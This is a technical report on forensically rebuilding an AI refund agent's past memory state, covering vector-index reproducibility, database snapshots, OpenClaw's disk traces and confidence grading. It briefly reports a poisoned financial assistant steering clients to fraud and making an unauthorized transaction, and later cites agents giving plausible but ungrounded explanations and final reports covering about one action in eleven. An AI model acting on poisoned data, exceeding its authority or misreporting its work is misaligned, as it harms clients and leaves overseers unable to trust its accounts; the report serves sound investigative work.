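A query's embedding is worth saving along with its text, because an investigator can then search the old vectors even if the provider has withdrawn the embedding model. An embedding of 1,536 numbers at four bytes each takes about 6 kB, so 5,000 searches a day would add about 30 MB.

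A repeated search can return different results if other memories have been added to the store, because all the memories compete for the same places in the results. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, tested this by running 100 queries on an index of about 7,920 documents, adding about 1,980 more documents and running the same queries again. On average, around 80% of the original top 50 results remained in the top 50, though the share ranged from 64% to 92% for individual queries on one common type of index. The results that remained kept the same order.

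Both findings follow from how the scores work. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection and took about 20% of the places in the results, and adding a document doesn't change how similar the others are to the query. So an investigator who runs June's query on July's store should expect newer memories to have displaced some of the results the agent saw. Excluding memories written after the refund helps and takes little effort, but it doesn't recover anything the store has overwritten or deleted.

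Changing the embedding model alters search results more. Wang and Tallent embedded 5,000 documents with three different models and compared the top 50 results for 100 queries, using exact search so that only the model varied. Any two models shared between 43% and 54% of their results and ranked the shared ones quite differently. Two versions of the same model might agree more often than these three did. But if the refund company had switched models on 1 July and re-embedded all its memories, including those restored from June, its search would work well and could still return different memories from the ones the agent received.

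An upgrade can leave the old vectors in place. The *May 2026 Release Notes* (2026) from Zilliz, the company behind the open-source vector database Milvus, describe how to add new embeddings as an extra field while the database stays in use. The application switches to the new field once it has an index. If the company running the agent keeps the old field until the retention period ends, an investigator can still search the older memories with the old embeddings.

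### Why a rebuilt index can return different memories

Exact search compares a query with every stored vector. It becomes slow with millions of vectors, so vector databases usually use approximate search, which examines a small share of them and finds most of the closest ones.

The best-known method is HNSW, short for hierarchical navigable small world, which *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (2016) introduced. It links each vector to some of its neighbors, and the links form a graph. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ANNLib*, describe how a search moves through such a graph. It starts with a list that contains only an entry point, then repeats these steps:

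1. Pick the vector on the list that is closest to the query and that the search hasn't visited yet.
2. Add that vector's neighbors to the list.
3. Cut the list back to the L closest vectors.
4. Stop if the search has visited everything on the list.

The search misses a close memory if every path to it runs through vectors that have dropped off the list. HNSW also has upper layers with fewer vectors, which help the search reach the right area quickly.

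Elliott and Clark (2024) explain the three main settings in *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall*. M is the number of links per vector, efConstruction is the number of candidates the database considers when it adds a vector, and efSearch is the length of the list during a search (L above). Higher values let the database find more of the true results but require more time or space. In their May 2024 survey of defaults, efSearch was 10 in Chroma and Redis, 40 in pgvector, 100 in Weaviate and 128 in Qdrant. An investigator who loads restored vectors into a different product and accepts its defaults may therefore get different results.

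Filters also affect what an approximate search finds. In a benchmark that Milvus (2023) published with version 2.3, an HNSW index found 95% of the true results without a filter and all of them when a filter excluded 99% of the data.

Even with the same vectors and settings, a rebuilt index may have different links. The database can link a new vector only to vectors already in the index, so the order of insertion matters. HNSW also makes random choices as it builds the graph, and if several threads share the work, they may finish in a different order each time. The refund agent's index grew one memory at a time, with updates and deletions in between, whereas a rebuild might load the surviving memories in order of their identifiers.

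Elliott and Clark measured how the order in which vectors are loaded affects recall, the share of the true top ten that a search finds. Ordering the vectors by the complexity of their neighborhoods changed recall by up to 12.8 percentage points. Few real databases would receive their data in that order, but loading an online shop's product images category by category also changed recall by up to 8 points.

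*Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) found smaller effects. Inserting the vectors in random order instead of file order raised accuracy by an average of 1.98 points on one dataset and 0.12 on another. On the first dataset, the gain shrank from 3.71 points at an efSearch of 25 to 0.83 at 520, so insertion order matters less when the search keeps a longer list.

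These figures are averages over many queries, but an investigator usually cares about one query. Two indexes that each find 95% of the true results may miss different memories. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* reports that building an index with several threads has no measurable effect on its quality, but for the same reason, this doesn't guarantee the same answer to a particular query.

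Researchers differ on whether approximate indexes return repeatable results. *Exact and Deterministic Patch Descriptor Retrieval via Hierarchical Normalization* (2026), which proposes an exact alternative, gives build order and the choice of entry point as reasons approximate searches return varying results. But Wang and Tallent found that approximate indexes can give identical results on every run in a test system with fixed random seeds and a fixed number of threads. The two positions are compatible if most of the variation arises while the database builds the index. A finished index searched from the same entry point with the same settings should keep returning the same results.

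Restoring the original index files is therefore the best option. If they no longer exist, the investigator can approximate them by replaying the change log in its original order into an empty index, including memories the agent later deleted, and using the same software version, settings and random seed.

### Exact search as a check

An exact search over the restored vectors avoids the uncertainty about the index. It is also fast enough for most agents. Comparing a query with 4,000 memories of 1,536 numbers each takes about six million multiplications, which a laptop can do in milliseconds. This Python function is sufficient:

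```python
import numpy as np

def exact_search(vectors, ids, query, k):
    v = vectors / np.linalg.norm(vectors, axis=1, keepdims=True)
    q = query / np.linalg.norm(query)
    scores = v @ q                            # cosine similarity to every memory
    best = np.argsort(-scores, kind="stable")[:k]
    return [(ids[i], float(scores[i])) for i in best]
```

If the agent's database used a different measure, such as Euclidean distance, the function should use that measure too. The caller has to apply any filters to `vectors` and `ids` beforehand.

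The output is the ranking that the agent's search was meant to return, which may differ from what the agent received. The approximate index may have missed a close memory or lagged behind the store, and a reranker may have changed the order afterwards.

An exact search is better at ruling a memory out than at proving that the agent received it. Suppose Aster's plan ranks first. The agent probably received it, but the index could have missed that one memory. Suppose instead that it ranks r-th and that the agent's search returned K results, where r is larger than K. The memory could have been among them only if the index missed at least

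r − K

of the closer memories. If it ranks 40th and the search returned five, the index must have missed at least 35 of the 39 memories ahead of it. A working index is very unlikely to do that. The argument doesn't apply if the agent could also find memories by keyword, and it is weaker if the index scores compressed copies of the vectors or a reranker chose the final five from a longer list.

If the original index survives, the investigator should run both an exact search and a search through that index. If Aster's plan appears only in the exact results, the agent may well have acted without it, even though it was in the store.

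### LanceDB and TileDB

Some vector databases can search a past state directly. LanceDB creates a new version of a table whenever a program adds, updates or deletes rows. An investigator can check out the last version from before the agent's search, which gives a read-only view, and search that:

```python
# T is 10 June, 14:31:52, in the same time zone as the listed versions
past = [v for v in table.list_versions() if v["timestamp"] <= T]
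table.checkout(max(v["version"] for v in past))
results = table.search(query_embedding).limit(5).to_list()
table.checkout_latest()
```

Updating the index also creates a new version, so checking out an old version may restore the old index too. A team should test this before relying on it, by repeating a search whose results it has saved. Maintenance such as compacting the table also increases the version number, so the number can't be used as a count of changes to memory.

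Restoring an old version makes it current again by adding a new version to the end of the history, so the versions in between remain. LanceDB also offers branches, which are separate lines of history that accept writes. An investigator can experiment on a branch without changing the agent's live memory.

The biggest danger is routine maintenance, because the `optimize()` call can by default delete versions more than seven days old. If the company ran it on 20 July, the investigator would find nothing from before 13 July, which was five weeks after the refund. A lower-level cleanup call has a default cutoff of two weeks, and LanceDB warns that versions it removes can't be checked out or restored.

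Both calls keep any version that has a tag, which is a label attached by a developer. The program that issues refunds could therefore tag the current version at each large payment, using the payment's identifier. Deleting the tag later makes the version eligible for cleanup again. A company that wants to investigate any action, not only large payments, has to lengthen the cleanup period instead.

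TileDB can open an index as of a chosen timestamp. TileDB's *Time Traveling* gives an example in which a program inserts vectors at time 1, updates some at times 2 to 4 and deletes others at time 5. A search as of time 1 ignores the later changes, and a search as of time 0 returns nothing. An investigator can also open the index for a range of times to apply only the changes made in that range. This can show what was added on a particular day, but a range that starts on 10 June would leave out Aster's plan, which the agent stored in May.

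TileDB timestamps each write with the current time unless the program supplies a different one. As with git commit dates, these timestamps are reliable evidence of when data was recorded only if the programs that write to memory can't set them.

### Milvus: from time travel to snapshots

Milvus once had a feature called time travel, which let users search the data as it was at a past moment. Milvus turned it off by default in version 2.2 to save disk space, then deprecated it in version 2.3 on 23 August 2023. The release notes cited the feature's "inactivity" and the difficulties it caused for the design of the database. "Inactivity" presumably means that few people used it, as would be expected of a feature that was off by default.

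In a later online discussion, *Alternatives to time travel in >=2.3*, a user asked for a replacement for time travel. The reply suggested periodic backups until Milvus 3.0, then expected in the second quarter of 2025, introduced snapshots. Version 3.0 came out on 16 July 2026, according to *Zilliz Announces Milvus 3.0* (Feng, 2026).

Zilliz's *Snapshots* explains that a snapshot in Milvus 3.0 stores manifests, which are lists of the files that made up the data and the index at that moment, instead of copying the vectors. The database keeps those files for as long as the snapshot exists. Creating a snapshot usually takes milliseconds, but in extreme cases a single one can double the cost of storage, because the database can't delete files the live data no longer uses.

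An investigator can search the old state with its original index by restoring the snapshot into a new collection (Milvus's term for a table). This takes seconds to minutes and leaves the live collection unchanged. According to Zilliz's *Manage Snapshots (SDK)*, restoring copies the index files instead of rebuilding the index. The repeated search can therefore follow the same links as the agent's.

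Several details can still leave the restored collection incomplete or unavailable:

- A snapshot contains only data that the database has already flushed, meaning written to permanent storage. Zilliz recommends that developers stop writing and call `flush()` first. Otherwise the snapshot may lack the newest memories, although the agent could have used them.
- If the collection deletes rows after a set time, the restored rows may already be past their limit. Zilliz advises turning this off or adjusting it before taking the snapshot.
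- A snapshot can only be restored within the same cluster, and it depends on the same stored files. Zilliz recommends separate backups for long-term protection.
- In the open-source version, the storage engine that snapshots need is off by default. Elestio's *Milvus 3.0 Went Lake-Native* warns that after turning it on, a team can't go back to version 2.6.

If the company takes nightly snapshots and keeps a change log, the investigator can restore the snapshot from the start of 10 June and apply the logged changes up to 14:31:52. Replaying the changes links the new vectors into the restored index in roughly the order the agent added them.

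Companies that rent Milvus from a cloud provider should check how long the provider keeps backups. Alibaba Cloud automatically backs up its Milvus service at 03:00 each day and keeps each backup for three days, according to a page from September 2025. On that schedule, the backup from the morning of the refund would have been deleted by about 13 June.

### Qdrant, Weaviate, Pinecone and pgvector

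Niksarli and Baheti note that Qdrant, Weaviate, Pinecone and Chroma generally assume one current embedding per document. Weaviate has a limited form of soft deletion and Qdrant has basic version tracking, but none of the four supports queries that combine valid time with record time.

Qdrant offers snapshots, and Weaviate and Pinecone offer backups. In all three, a saved copy can't be searched until someone restores it. These copies are intended for recovery after a failure, so a company may keep only the latest few.

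A developer can still make past states searchable in these products by saving each version of a memory as a separate entry, with its own vector and record time. Searches can then filter by record time, as in a bitemporal store.

The same approach works well with pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database. If the table has the record-time columns described earlier, this query repeats the agent's search for its top five memories on 10 June:

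```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL enable_indexscan = off;      -- compare every row: exact search

SELECT id, memory, 1 - (embedding <=> '[1, 0]') AS similarity
FROM   customer_memory
WHERE  recorded_from <= '2026-06-10 14:31:52'
  AND  (recorded_to IS NULL OR recorded_to > '2026-06-10 14:31:52')
ORDER  BY embedding <=> '[1, 0]'
LIMIT  5;

COMMIT;
```

The operator `<=>` computes cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. With the vectors from the example above, Aster's plan comes first with 0.96. The old row keeps its original embedding, so a later change of model doesn't affect the repeated search as long as the query's embedding also comes from the old model.

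Without such columns, a company can use PostgreSQL's point-in-time recovery to restore the whole database to a chosen moment on another server. This requires a base backup from before that moment and an unbroken archive of the database's own log since the backup.

A database's built-in as-of queries may not cover vector search. For example, Yugabyte's *time travel query* lists vector indexes as unsupported in its as-of queries.

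### Three research designs

Researchers have recently proposed several ways to search old vectors faster or store them in less space. Prajapati (2026), in *LiveVectorLake*, combines a vector database for current text with a cheaper archive for history. Shen and colleagues' ANNLib, a programming library, keeps past versions of the index itself. Chung and Zhao (2026), in *A Versioned Unified Graph Index for Dynamic Timestamp-Aware Nearest Neighbor Search*, present TiGER, which searches for vectors from chosen periods. They differ in what they mean by time:

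| Design | Test | Result | Time it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveVectorLake (January 2026) | 100 synthetic documents in five versions, with 20 historical queries | All 20 answers correct, with a median of 1.2 seconds compared with 65 milliseconds for current text | Record time, with a start and an end |
| ANNLib (July 2026) | Indexes built in batches, with every version kept | Up to 70.4% less memory than a plain list of versions | The order of snapshots, without clock times |
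| TiGER (August 2026) | Standard datasets divided into 2,500 or 5,000 artificial time steps | Up to five times as many searches per second as two filtering methods | The insertion time of each vector, without an end |

LiveVectorLake comes closest to what an investigator needs. It splits documents into paragraphs and hashes each one to detect changes. Current paragraphs go into Milvus, while the archive keeps every version with the times when it became active and when another replaced it. Prajapati calls these times `valid_from` and `valid_to`, but they act as record time because they track when a paragraph was current in the store, not when its content was true. For a historical query, the system loads the archive as it stood at the chosen time, removes paragraphs that weren't active then, and runs an exact search on the rest.

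The agent would have used the approximate index in Milvus, so the repeated search could return different results from the ones it received. The archive could also be wrong. The function that adds a document takes the time as an input, so a program could backdate a change. The system also ignores capitalization when it computes a hash, so it would not detect an edit that only changed "US customers" to "us customers". Twenty queries on synthetic text are enough to show that the design works, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on a large store.

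ANNLib versions the links of the approximate index, which LiveVectorLake leaves out. Most links stay the same from one version to the next, so copying the whole graph for every snapshot would waste a lot of memory. ANNLib instead stores each vector's links in a list shared across versions and adds only the new links when they change. Each version records how far along the list its links extend.

This method saves space because a new version can keep links that an ordinary index would have dropped. Shen and colleagues argue that the extra links slow a search slightly without making it less accurate. If the agent used the same structure, an investigator's repeated search should follow the original path, because the extra links were there at the time. The paths could differ if the company kept ANNLib's history alongside a different live index. The tests measured memory and build time but didn't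 compare repeated searches with the original results. One variant, which also supports branches, took 1.13 to 3.33 times as long to build as a simple baseline, and turning on snapshots multiplied the build time by a further 1.22.

ANNLib numbers its snapshots in sequence. To find the snapshot that was current at 14:31:52 on 10 June, a company would have to save the clock time or the change log position with each number.

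TiGER records when each vector was inserted and searches only vectors from the periods the user selects. A user could, for example, search only news articles from one week. To reconstruct the refund agent's memory, an investigator would have to select everything inserted up to the time of the past search. That selection would include memories the agent had deleted by then, because TiGER doesn't record when a vector was deleted. Chung and Zhao tested only insertions, so they didn't encounter this problem.

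The reported speed may not apply to such a query either. The tests selected at most 50 time steps from histories of 2,500 or 5,000, which is 2% or less. An investigator who wants the state halfway through such a history needs at least 1,250 steps. Chung and Zhao found that filtering during an ordinary search, one of the two methods they compared with TiGER, works better as the selected period gets longer. For an investigation, a plain filter on record time followed by an exact search is simpler and handles deleted and overwritten memories correctly.

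## Rebuilding a past memory state after an incident

When the investigation opens on 20 July, the refund agent is probably still answering customers. Any session may overwrite another memory, and the next consolidation may merge a few more. The investigator has to stop these losses before working out what the store held in June. The steps, in order, are:

1. Stop the agent and its scheduled consolidation.
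2. Suspend the automatic deletion of memories, versions, logs and transcripts.
3. Copy the stores before anyone opens them through the agent.
4. Export every version that a database or hosted service still has.
5. Establish when the action took place and how far each clock was off.
6. Rebuild the store as it stood at that time.
7. Check the result against traces that the memory system didn't produce.

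### Stopping further losses

Stopping the agent means blocking new sessions and background jobs while leaving the machine on. Consolidation often runs on its own schedule, so disabling the chat service may not stop it. In the refund case it runs at 02:00, so an investigator who starts in the afternoon has until then to stop it. If the company can't do without the agent, it can start a second one on a copy of the store and leave the original store untouched.

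Switching off the machine would erase its working memory (RAM). *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of programs that run language models on a user's own computer, captured RAM during the chats and disk images before and after them, because a prompt may never be written to disk. Forty days after the refund, RAM is unlikely to contain anything from 10 June, but an investigator who arrives within an hour of the incident should capture it first.

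A company can turn off its own cleanup jobs, but it usually can't pause a provider's retention limits. Google, for example, keeps the revisions of a deleted memory for 48 hours. Exporting data from hosted services is therefore more urgent than copying files on the company's own disks.

The investigator should copy files and databases directly, because searching through the agent's normal interface can change the memory store. SQLite, a database that many agents use, often writes recent changes to a second file whose name ends in `-wal`. A copy without that file may lack the newest memories, and opening the original in a database viewer can merge the two files. It is safer to copy both while the agent is stopped, save a hash of each copy, and open only a duplicate.

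The export should cover everything, including transcripts, instruction files and configuration, because nobody knows yet which memories the agent retrieved. Exporting is much faster if the company has prepared for it. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems*, a framework from an industry coalition, recommends that companies capture prompt logs, tool executions and changes to memory before an incident.

### What to collect first

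Digital forensics has a long-standing rule that investigators should first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapted the rule to AI systems in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, listing nine layers from most to least volatile. The right-hand column applies this order to the refund agent.

| | Evidence | Refund agent on 20 July |
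|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips that run the model | Gone |
| 2 | The assembled context window | Gone unless someone logged it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Gone unless someone captured them |
| 4 | RAM of the computer that runs the agent program | Holds current sessions, hardly anything from June |
| 5 | Logs of requests to the model | Depends on the retention period |
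| 6 | Document and vector stores | Present but changed |
| 7 | Saved tool calls and agent memory | Transcripts may survive; Aster's memory has changed twice |
| 8 | Model weights | With the model's provider |
| 9 | Training data and its history | With the model's provider |

The order is a good starting point, but it places agent memory in the same layer as saved tool calls, below the logs. Tool-call records mostly just accumulate, but a nightly job can rewrite a memory. An investigator should therefore list when each item will next change or expire and collect the items in that order. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated across real investigations.

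Investigators' access also limits what they can collect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish white-box access (the model's weights and training data), grey-box access (logs, prompts, retrieval stores and tool calls) and black-box access (only inputs, outputs and timing). In their example, a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorized transaction. The model's provider has white-box access and traces the steering with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm that deployed the assistant has grey-box access and finds with medium confidence that the suspect entry in the retrieval store doesn't reproduce the behavior by itself. The regulator has black-box access and reaches a low-confidence conclusion, partly because the provider has updated the model since the incident.

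Those grades concern why the assistant misbehaved. The deployer is usually in the best position to establish what the assistant remembered, because the memory store and the transcripts are on the deployer's systems. An investigator can't tell from the provider's weights what was in Aster's file. With a hosted memory service, the provider holds the store as well as the weights, and the deployer gets only what the service returns.

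A regulator has to ask one of them for copies, and should ask early because providers have no standard way of disclosing such evidence. A useful request would cover the whole store with hashes, its version history, the transcripts from before and after the action, and the exact model version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behavior and the model, configuration and retrieval state behind it. The shared marker described earlier gives a company this link in its own records, but a regulator would still have to trust those records.

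### The OpenClaw study

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. It takes requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can run commands, send email and manage a calendar. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Gruber and Hilgert examined the traces it leaves on disk. They describe the work as the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

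The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might save data. Then they installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian Linux, sent the agent text and voice messages, added calendar events and had it delegate work to subagents. They did these one at a time and saved an image of the disk after each action, including the installation. A program compared each image with the one before and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, changed its name or content, or received a new timestamp. The researchers filtered out changes that the operating system makes by itself, opened the remaining files and compared the contents with what they had entered. This produced a map of OpenClaw's files that other investigators can use without repeating the experiment.

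Most of the agent's memory is in text files:

- MEMORY.md holds selected long-term memories, and OpenClaw inserts it into the system prompt.
- A separate file for each day holds notes that the agent adds when a user asks it to remember something. The agent has instructions to read the two most recent files when a session starts.
- USER.md holds details about the user, such as time zone, current projects and preferences.
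- An SQLite database can hold pieces of the memory files with their embeddings.

MEMORY.md and USER.md contain only their current text, so the study looked for ways to recover earlier text. The program's logs were a poor source because OpenClaw deleted those older than 24 hours whenever it started or someone changed its logging settings. Restarting the agent to see whether it still worked, or asking it for more detailed logs, could therefore delete the logs from the day of the incident.

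OpenClaw also kept a report on the system prompt, which could list the path and length of each file inserted into the prompt. The report was sometimes missing, and when present it might reflect only the latest state. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its context command uses a report captured from the most recent run if one is available.

Even the right report contains only character counts, although these can occasionally help. "Enterprise" is two letters longer than "Standard", so if Aster's plan was in an inserted file, a count two characters higher than the corrected file's would be consistent with the older wording. This comparison is reliable only if nothing else in the file was edited.

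Session transcripts were the richest source. They recorded each tool call with its arguments and result, so whenever the agent read, wrote or edited a memory file, the transcript preserved text from that file. Gruber and Hilgert propose assembling these fragments into an approximate timeline of what each file contained. Deleting a session left its transcript on disk under a new name that included the deletion time. If the logs still existed, an investigator could also compare them with the transcripts, since a tool call that appeared only in the log might mean that someone had altered the transcript.

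Investigators could recover earlier settings from backups of the configuration file. To find the settings at a given moment, the investigator picks the latest backup whose saved modification time is before that moment. The settings matter for memory because they determine which model ran and what the agent was allowed to do.

#### What the traces can't show

A transcript contains only what passed through the agent's tools, so it misses any edits a user makes directly. OpenClaw also didn't save the context window it assembled for each model call. In a long session, it could summarize earlier parts of the conversation to make room, so text the agent had read might be missing from later inputs. The transcript marks where it did this.

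The traces also varied between runs, although configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder under fixed conditions, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file called HEARTBEAT.md. An empty list of scheduled jobs therefore doesn't show that nobody asked for a reminder, and an investigator has to check every place the agent could have recorded one.

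The study covered one product on one operating system. It left out RAM and network traffic, and it didn't test how long the evidence survives in ordinary use.

#### Newer versions of OpenClaw

According to OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles*, the program now records compiled context and submitted prompts by default, which partly fills the largest gap that Gruber and Hilgert found in their earlier study. The recording is temporary, and it may be incomplete because OpenClaw shortens very long texts, a crash can lose unsaved events, and a user can turn the feature off.

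OpenClaw has moved transcripts from text files into an SQLite database for each agent. Its *Session management deep dive* warns that if the user connects to an agent on a remote machine, the database is on that machine, so a copy of the user's laptop would miss it.

Most of this evidence has an expiry date. These are the current defaults, from OpenClaw's *Logging*, OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* and the pages on trajectories and consolidation:

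| Evidence | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Current wording of MEMORY.md | The next consolidation, at 03:00 |
| Log files | 24 hours |
| Sessions of scheduled jobs that run separately | 24 hours |
| Run history of scheduled jobs | 7 days |
| Compiled context and prompts | 14 days, and only the latest 10 MiB of each session |
| Other sessions | 30 days, after which OpenClaw archives lasting conversations and deletes disposable automated ones |

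If the refund agent ran on OpenClaw, the record of its input on 10 June would have expired on 24 June. Before July 2026, however, OpenClaw kept these records in separate files ending in `.trajectory.jsonl`, and some may still be on the disk. The current export command ignores these files, so the investigator should look for them directly, before anyone runs `openclaw sessions cleanup --enforce`, which can remove old ones.

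OpenClaw calls its consolidation process "dreaming", as Anthropic does. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes it as on by default, but an earlier edition of the page described it as off by default and gave a different location for its working data. The investigator therefore needs to know which version was installed in June. Where dreaming did run, the investigator may have fairly good records, because OpenClaw now saves the old MEMORY.md in a database before each rewrite and adds a short account of what it merged or replaced to DREAMS.md.

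For an OpenClaw agent, the best way to begin is to stop its main process, the Gateway, because this also stops the scheduled jobs that the process runs. The investigator then copies the whole state directory and any older logs in `/tmp/openclaw`. If the agent has to run again before the inquiry is over, these settings turn off dreaming and the automatic removal of sessions:

```json
{
  "session": { "maintenance": { "mode": "warn" } },
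  "cron": { "sessionRetention": false },
  "plugins": { "entries": { "memory-core": { "config": {
    "dreaming": { "enabled": false }
  } } } }
}
```

Logs and prompt records have their own cleanup, so the copy has to come before the restart.

### Fixing the time of the action

The payment log records the refund at 14:32:10, and the agent's server, which uses a different clock, records the memory search at 14:31:52. If the server's clock was two minutes ahead of the payment system's, the search took place at 14:29:52 by the payment system's clock, so it could not have returned a change someone made to a memory at 14:31 by that clock.

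An investigator can find the difference between the two systems' clocks from an event that both recorded. Gruber and Hilgert found that Telegram messages reach OpenClaw with a header giving the UTC time to the minute, and that the transcript adds its own timestamp. Suppose a header reads 14:20 and the transcript reads 14:21:30. The customer sent the message between 14:20:00 and 14:21:00, so if it arrived immediately, the server's clock was between 30 and 90 seconds fast. A slow delivery would also make the clock look fast, so the investigator should compare several messages and rely most on those with the smallest difference.

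Time zones cause larger errors. OpenClaw names its log files by the machine's local date. On a server in Auckland, which is 12 hours ahead of UTC in June, a refund at 14:32 UTC on 10 June would be in the file for 11 June.

The exact clock offset often makes no difference. The investigator can check whether the relevant memory changed within, say, five minutes before or after the action. Aster's memory next changed almost two days after the refund, so no plausible clock error affects the result.

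### The refund case with a version history

If the company kept the change log and snapshots described earlier, it can rebuild the store as of log position 10,803, the position given in the read record. The rebuilt store contains version 1 of mem-17, the "Enterprise" entry of 20 May. The next change to mem-17 in the log is the correction of 12 June.

Before relying on the rebuilt state, the investigator should check the log for missing sequence numbers and for entries whose old text doesn't match the new text from the previous change to the same memory. The investigator can also replay the log to 20 July and compare the result with the copy of the live store. Any difference means a change bypassed the log or the log is damaged. A match strongly supports the rebuilt state, though it can't exclude an edit that someone made outside the log and reversed before the next logged change.

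The last step is to compare the rebuilt memory state with traces from other systems. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that AI systems leave from planning to everyday use, and advises investigators to search all of these stages regardless of where the problem seems to have arisen. The list includes backups, caches, vector databases, data that third parties collected about users, and the usage and billing logs of the company that hosts the model. Those logs may be the only evidence left when investigators cannot access the model itself.

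For the refund, a backup from midnight on 11 June could confirm the wording in the store. The model host's usage log could confirm that the agent called the model just before 14:32, and might also show how long the input was. An email from Aster could show whether the customer had mentioned a plan.

### The refund case without a version history

Suppose the company kept no versions, snapshots or read records. The agent's memory is a directory of text files, and Aster's plan was in customers.txt. The agent program inserts this file into the prompt at the start of each session, so the transcript of 10 June contains no tool call that read it. Only the transcripts from 9 and 12 June help. They show that the agent read the file at 16:20 on the 9th, when it contained "Aster is on the Enterprise plan", and overwrote it at 10:05 on the 12th.

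This Python function collects such evidence for one file. It takes the successful tool calls in order and returns the last known text before time T, the moment of the call that established it, and any periods in which something else must have changed the file:

```python
def rebuild(calls, path, T):
    text, seen, outside = None, None, []
    for c in calls:                       # successful calls, oldest first
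        if c.path != path or c.time > T:
            continue
        if c.tool == "edit":
            if text is None:
                continue                  # no known text to apply the edit to
            if c.old not in text:
                outside.append((seen, c.time))
                text = None               # unknown until the next read or write
                continue
            text = text.replace(c.old, c.new, 1)
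        else:                             # a read or write gives the whole file
            if c.tool == "read" and text is not None and c.text != text:
                outside.append((seen, c.time))
            text = c.text
        seen = c.time
    return text, seen, outside
```

For 14:32 on 10 June, the function returns the text with "Enterprise" and the time 16:20 on 9 June. It assumes that each read returned the complete file. It also misses changes the agent made with shell commands, which the investigator has to look for in the transcript.

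An outside edit can be detected if the agent's next read returns text that doesn't match the rebuilt memory. The mismatch shows the period in which the edit happened, but not the exact time or who made it, and there is no mismatch if someone reverses the edit before that read. In the refund case, 65 hours and 45 minutes passed between the read on 9 June and the overwrite on 12 June, and the refund came 22 hours and 12 minutes after the read. Someone could have corrected the plan by hand on the morning of 10 June.

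The call on 12 June is stronger evidence if it replaced a phrase than if it rewrote the whole file. If the agent rewrote the whole file, the transcript contains only the new text, and a single outside edit before the refund would be enough to make the conclusion wrong. If the agent used an edit command to replace one phrase with another, the transcript also contains the old phrase, and the command would have failed unless that phrase was in the file. In that case, "Enterprise" was in the file at both ends of the gap. For the store to have held "Standard" at 14:32, somebody must have changed the plan before the refund and changed it back within the next 43 hours and 33 minutes.

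The investigator can estimate the risk of a single edit from the file's own history. Suppose that mismatched reads elsewhere in the transcripts suggest that people edit the file by hand about once every 30 days. If such edits occur at random, the probability of at least one in a period of t days is

1 − e^(−t/30)

For the 22 hours before the refund, t is 0.925 and the probability is about 3%. Only some of those edits would concern Aster, so the risk is probably lower. The estimate is useless if somebody had a reason to change this memory, such as a recent complaint from Aster.

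A single old copy could fill the gap in the record. If a backup from midnight on 11 June contains customers.txt with "Enterprise" and a last-modified time of 20 May, the file probably hadn't changed between that date and the backup, although some programs can preserve or set that time. Transcripts of other sessions may also show the file being read closer to the time of the refund. The investigator can't use the refund itself as evidence, even though $4,800 fits the Enterprise limit, because the purpose of rebuilding the memory is to explain why the agent paid that amount.

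### A scale for reporting confidence

Both versions of the inquiry conclude that the store held "Enterprise" at 14:32, and a reader of the final report needs to know which kind of evidence supports it. Four grades are enough:

| Grade | When it applies | Example from the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A saved version or read record gives the content at that moment | The read record lists mem-17 version 1, and the saved version contains its text |
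| Rebuilt from a complete log | The investigator derived the content from logged changes and found no gap in the log | The other memories in the store at position 10,803 |
| Inferred from traces | Evidence from before or after the moment supports the content, but an unrecorded change was possible | The transcripts of 9 and 12 June |
| Unknown | The evidence fits more than one answer | Only the merged memory in the July store survives, and it fits three different histories |

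Each statement needs its own grade. An investigator might grade "the store held Enterprise" as "recorded" but "the system put that memory into the model's input" as "unknown". A state rebuilt from a log counts as "inferred" if nobody checked whether the log was complete.

The grades describe how the investigator reached a statement and don't translate into probabilities. Something inferred from a backup made ten minutes before the action can be almost certain, while a recorded version can be false if someone tampered with the record. The report should therefore give the reason along with the grade. For the transcripts of 9 and 12 June, it could read:

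> We infer from traces that the store held "Aster is on the Enterprise plan" at 14:32 on 10 June. The agent read this text on 9 June at 16:20 and replaced it on 12 June at 10:05. We can't rule out a manual edit in between.

Grading statements by their evidence differs from the approach of Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who attach high, medium and low confidence to levels of access. A deployer with full access to its own systems may still have deleted every version of a memory, and a regulator with very little access may receive one authentic read record that settles the question. It makes sense for a report to state the investigator's access once at the beginning and then grade each statement by its evidence.

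### Why not ask the agent?

If an investigator opens a new chat and asks, "Which plan did you have on file for Aster on 10 June?", the agent will find the Standard plan in its current store. It may then give a convincing explanation of why it paid $4,800 anyway.

The original session, if it is still open, is more useful because its context may include the tool results from 10 June. The investigator can also read those results directly in the transcript, so the agent adds only its own account of its reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) repeats Sarkar's argument that a model produces such an explanation through the same process as any other output, without access to information about how it reached the earlier output. The paper also notes that models with similar accuracy can explain their decisions quite differently.

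Agents' accounts of their actions are incomplete even when written right after the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions, using 5,851 sessions from real developers and 355,942 tool calls. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. A model that read only the final message could recover about a fifth of the log, measured by the types of action in it. Neither figure depended on whether the developer later had to correct the work.

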